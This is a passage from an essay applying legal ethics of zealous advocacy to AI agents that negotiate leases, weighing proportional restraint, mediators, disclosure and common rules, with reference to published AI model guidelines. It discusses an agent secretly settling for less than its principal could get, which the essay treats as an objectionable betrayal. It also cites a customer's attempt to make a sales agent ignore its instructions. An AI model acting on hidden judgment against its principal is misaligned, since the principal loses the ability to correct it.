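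Freedman's lawyer still has to obey the law and professional rules. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to the other side, though they do not generally require lawyers to volunteer facts that would help it. But in 1986 the association advised that a lawyer who notices that the other side has accidentally left an agreed term out of a contract should point out the omission. Courts may also release someone from a contract based on a basic mistake that the other side knew about. So if the tenant's agent has misread $2,400 as $1,400, even a zealous landlord's agent should speak up, if only because the landlord may be unable to enforce the lease. The landlord's agent does not have to speak up when the tenant's agent is merely a poor judge of rents.

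Freedman also held that taking on a client is a moral decision that the lawyer must answer for. AI largely removes this check, because a developer sells the same agent to almost anyone who pays and nobody decides whether this particular landlord deserves an advocate.

### Is zeal easier to justify for the weak?

Luban would let lawyers represent the powerless with full zeal, but usually not the powerful. Ellmann (1990), in *Lawyering for Justice in a Flawed Democracy*, sets out the test behind this view. A professional role can excuse conduct that ordinary morality forbids only if the institution is morally justified, the institution requires the role, the role requires a certain kind of behaviour, and the act is an instance of that behaviour. Luban thinks the civil adversary system meets the first condition only weakly, so it can't excuse much. But he would let a lawyer representing a refrigerator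 buyer against a large finance company fight as hard as a criminal defence lawyer. Wasserman (1990), in *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?*, explains that this zeal helps to balance an "otherwise lopsided contest", an argument the finance company's lawyer cannot make.

The landlord's agent can't either if the landlord owns 500 flats. If the landlord's agent were instead about to accept a rent of $1,200, the tenant's agent would have a better excuse for taking it.

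Ellmann objects that Luban's rule is ambiguous and in some respects unfair. Luban's treatment of rape trials shows how hard it can be to say who is powerless. The defendant faces the state, but Luban would restrain the defense lawyer because he thinks the victim needs protection too. Leases raise similar difficulties, since a retired woman who lives on the rent from one flat may have less money than her tenant but a much better AI agent.

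Wasserman thinks Luban's test has a deeper problem. The test asks lawyers to weigh each act by how much it contributes to the good the institution does, but a single act rarely makes a difference to an institution. In the Lake Pleasant case, two lawyers knew their client had killed two missing teenagers, and kept quiet while the families still hoped to find them alive. Luban excuses their silence because confidentiality protects defendants from the state. Wasserman replies that the lawyers might have been able to tip off the authorities discreetly without weakening criminal defence as a whole.

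This objection is weaker against a developer's rules for AI. A lawyer who breaks one confidence affects one case, but a rule about outmatched opponents applies to every negotiation the model conducts. If the rule made landlords stop trusting their agents, or saved thousands of tenants from overpaying, either effect would be large enough to weigh.

### Restraint in proportion to the imbalance

William Simon, another American legal scholar, defended something close to proportional restraint in *The Practice of Justice* (1998). He argued that lawyers should do what seems likely to promote justice in the particular case, and by justice he meant the legal merits, not the lawyer's personal morality. A lawyer can mostly leave the result to a well-informed judge and a competent opposing lawyer, but the less reliable they are, the more responsibility she has to take for it herself. In the dispute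 over the floor, the landlord's agent might have to produce the repair log if it saw that the tenant's agent would never ask for it and the judge would never find out about it.

Simon starts from the merits of the case and Luban from the parties' relative power, so they can disagree. If a poor tenant did ruin the floor, Luban's rule might still allow her agent full zeal against a large landlord, while Simon's would not allow the agent to mislead the court. Simon's approach gives less guidance about the rent, because there is no legally correct rent. The nearest equivalent is a rent that two well-informed parties might have agreed on.

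An agent that favours the landlord even slightly will still push for every dollar, so restraint requires a limit on the price. Let *M* be the top of the normal range, *X* the rent that the other side is willing to accept, and *g* the gap between the agents, from 0 when they are equally capable to 1 when the tenant has no useful help. A proportional limit would be:

highest permitted rent = *M* + (1 − *g*)(*X* − *M*)

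In this case, *M* is $1,850 and *X* is $2,400. The landlord's agent could take the full $2,400 against an equal, $2,125 if *g* were 0.5, and only $1,850 if *g* were 1.

Professional rules on dealing with people who have no lawyer are less demanding, and they don't require anyone to measure how much weaker the opponent is. Under the American Bar Association's model rule 4.3, a lawyer must not suggest to an unrepresented person that she is neutral. If the person seems to misunderstand her role, she must try to correct the misunderstanding. She must not give the person legal advice, other than to get a lawyer, when the person's interests may conflict with her client's. But she may still negotiate, and the rule doesn't stop her from getting a very good deal. Solicitors in England and Wales have a broader duty not to abuse their position by taking unfair advantage of others.

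An AI version of rule 4.3 would be useful because people may easily misunderstand whom an agent works for. Most assistants help whoever is talking to them, so a tenant who chats with the landlord's agent may assume it is helping her. The agent should tell her it works for the landlord. The rule would do less for a tenant who has a bad agent, since it depends on whether she has a representative at all.

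### Handing the decision to a shared mediator

A neutral mediator would treat the tenant's readiness to pay $2,400 as a sign of bad advice and might propose $1,800. This protects her better than the other two answers. But the landlord would then get $600 a month less than he was about to get, and his agent has no authority to make that choice for him. At most, it can recommend a mediator and decline to continue without one. Landlords are more likely to accept mediation if they agree to it before they know who has the better agent.

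Agents can also mislead a mediator. In the first tenant's negotiation, a mediator who knew the landlord's minimum of $1,700 and the tenant's maximum of $2,000 might propose $1,850. If the landlord's agent claimed that his minimum was $1,900, the proposal would rise to $1,950. If the tenant's agent also claimed that she could pay no more than $1,800, the mediator would see no possible deal, although there was a surplus of $300. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both limits are private and a deal might not be worthwhile, no voluntary arrangement can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. A shared mediator therefore reduces the value of skilful bargaining but does not eliminate it.

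People may also mistake a mediator for their own representative. In 1907 Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, tried to help both a failing leather business and its creditors, a role that became known as "counsel for the situation". When his firm later took steps against the business, one of the business's owners, James Lennox, complained that he had thought Brandeis was his lawyer. The American Bar Association now requires a lawyer who acts as a neutral to tell unrepresented parties that she does not represent them. An AI mediator should do the same, especially if it runs on a model that a party already uses as a personal assistant.

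A mediator also leaves the weaker party without an advocate. A tenant may do better with a good agent who argues for her than with a mediator who weighs her interests against her landlord's, and Luban allows zeal on her side for this reason.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from others whose interests it should still consider. In one example, Claude negotiates for one person with another agent, perhaps another copy of Claude, that represents someone else. Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party but "without representing their interests in the negotiation". Claude should also be courteous to the other agent if that agent is courteous, and may become suspicious of it if it shows ill intent.

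This is partisanship with limits on conduct. The passage does not distinguish between strong and weak opponents. If the tenant's agent asked whether $2,400 was normal, Claude could not honestly answer yes. It is less clear whether being considerate would require Claude to raise the matter unprompted. The passage also includes concern for the wellbeing of people in the conversation, but this tenant is not one of them, because her agent speaks for her.

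The web edition of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* calls the document the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. But it applies to general-access models, and Anthropic has some specialised models that don't fully fit it.

OpenAI announced the current version of its rules on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The first of its five core values is faithfulness to human intent. Another is care, which includes attention to "the circumstances of those affected" and respect for social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Newsroom America describes the guidance on social norms as a default. A principal's instructions override defaults of this kind, so the landlord might be able to set that guidance aside.

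The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* from a year earlier (2025) told the model to use third parties' preferences to help interpret its instructions. But it also forbade the model to adopt goals of its own, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". In one example, a customer tells a car dealer's sales agent to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1, and the agent should refuse. This protects the agent's principal, the dealer, but the example doesn't cover a customer who is about to overpay.

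The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged between the two versions. He quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's agency. The model may raise considerations its user has overlooked, but the user decides. An OpenAI agent could therefore tell the landlord that the tenant seems badly advised, but it would have little basis for cutting the rent on its own initiative.

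Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as described. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes.

### Can an agent tell who is weaker?

Proportional restraint depends on *g*, which an agent can only guess from a few messages. Suppose 20% of opponents are outmatched, and the agent classifies both weak and capable opponents correctly 80% of the time. In 100 negotiations, it will identify 16 of the 20 weak opponents and wrongly label 16 of the 80 capable ones as weak. Half of its restraint would go to opponents who don't need it, and capable agents would also learn to pretend to be weak.

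A better rule would depend on the price, which both sides can see. When a deal falls far outside the normal range, the landlord's agent would tell the other side what similar flats rent for and ask whether the tenant still wants to go ahead. The agent doesn't have to decide who is weaker, because someone who already knows the range loses nothing by hearing it again. If the tenant must live near a particular hospital and is willing to pay $2,400 to do so, she can confirm the deal. The landlord loses only the gains that depended on her ignorance, and the efficiency defence of markets gives him little claim to those gains.

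A weak agent may ignore the warning, so the landlord's agent should ask it to get the tenant's own confirmation. Contacting her directly would make it easy to exploit her, which is why American lawyers generally may not discuss a case with someone another lawyer represents in it unless that lawyer consents.

### Does restraint betray the principal?

If the landlord's agent quietly settles for $1,850, the landlord doesn't get the partisan he paid for. He can't correct the agent's judgment, because he doesn't know about it. This is a strong objection to secret restraint, but not to restraint that a developer announces in advance or that an agent discusses with its principal.

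Lawyers have long been able to raise moral objections openly. Ellmann points out that American professional codes temper partisanship more than Luban suggests. Lawyers may turn down cases, refuse to use repugnant tactics and advise clients on what is "morally just as well as legally permissible". But if the client disagrees, the lawyer must usually either carry on or withdraw. Similarly, the landlord's agent could tell him that the tenant is about to pay $550 a month more than the top of the range, and ask whether to accept or let her side know first. A landlord who wants to keep a reliable tenant may well prefer to tell her.

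If he doesn't, the agent's withdrawal will protect her less than a lawyer's might. A client whose lawyer withdraws has to find and pay another one, but the landlord can accept the $2,400 in one message. A large landlord can also avoid the discussion by giving the agent a standing instruction to accept any rent that tenants offer. Anthropic tells Claude to follow unexplained business instructions that plausibly have a legitimate purpose, and to be more sceptical as the potential harm grows. Charging a high but lawful rent has an obvious business purpose, so Claude would probably follow this instruction in most cases.

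### Would users switch to a more ruthless agent?

Suppose one renewal in 50 offers a windfall like this one. A landlord with 500 flats would lose about $66,000 a year by using an agent that gives these windfalls up, and so would have good reason to switch to another agent. A landlord with one flat would lose an average of $132 a year and might not bother to switch, especially since people often can't tell how well their agent has bargained. Voluntary restraint by one developer would therefore have the least effect on large landlords, who can do the most harm.

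Some kinds of restraint cost users very little. Inventing rival buyers was not profitable in Pan and colleagues' experiments, so a developer can forbid that kind of lying without giving its customers much reason to leave. But users lose money when their agent gives up an advantage that comes from the other side's ignorance.

One response is to make agents disclose how strong they are, so that the weaker side can protect itself. A tenant might be told that the landlord's agent usually gets $90 a month above the local average from tenants who use the same agent as she does. She could then switch agents, ask for more time or look at other flats. The name of the model would be less useful, since it would mean little to most tenants. An independent body would have to collect the results, because the landlord has no reason to publish them. Disclosure would help a tenant least where she has no alternative,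 and it might even persuade her not to negotiate at all.

Common rules for all agents would deal with switching more directly. A rule for home leases could require every agent to identify its principal and make no false factual claims. If the rent was more than 15% above or below the normal range, the agents would also have to tell both principals the range and wait a day for them to confirm. The rule would protect a landlord whose agent was about to accept $1,200 as well as a tenant whose agent was about to accept $2,400, so nobody would have to decide which side was weaker.

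A legislature could attach the rule to the lease rather than the model, for example by letting the tenant reclaim the excess rent if she never confirmed it. The landlord would then gain nothing by switching to a ruthless agent or altering an open-weight model. He could still ask for $2,120, just below the rule's threshold, and collect $3,240 a year more than the top of the normal range. That is about half what he would have gained without the rule. The authority that sets the range would also have to watch for landlords treating the threshold as a target, because rents that rose towards it would raise the range.
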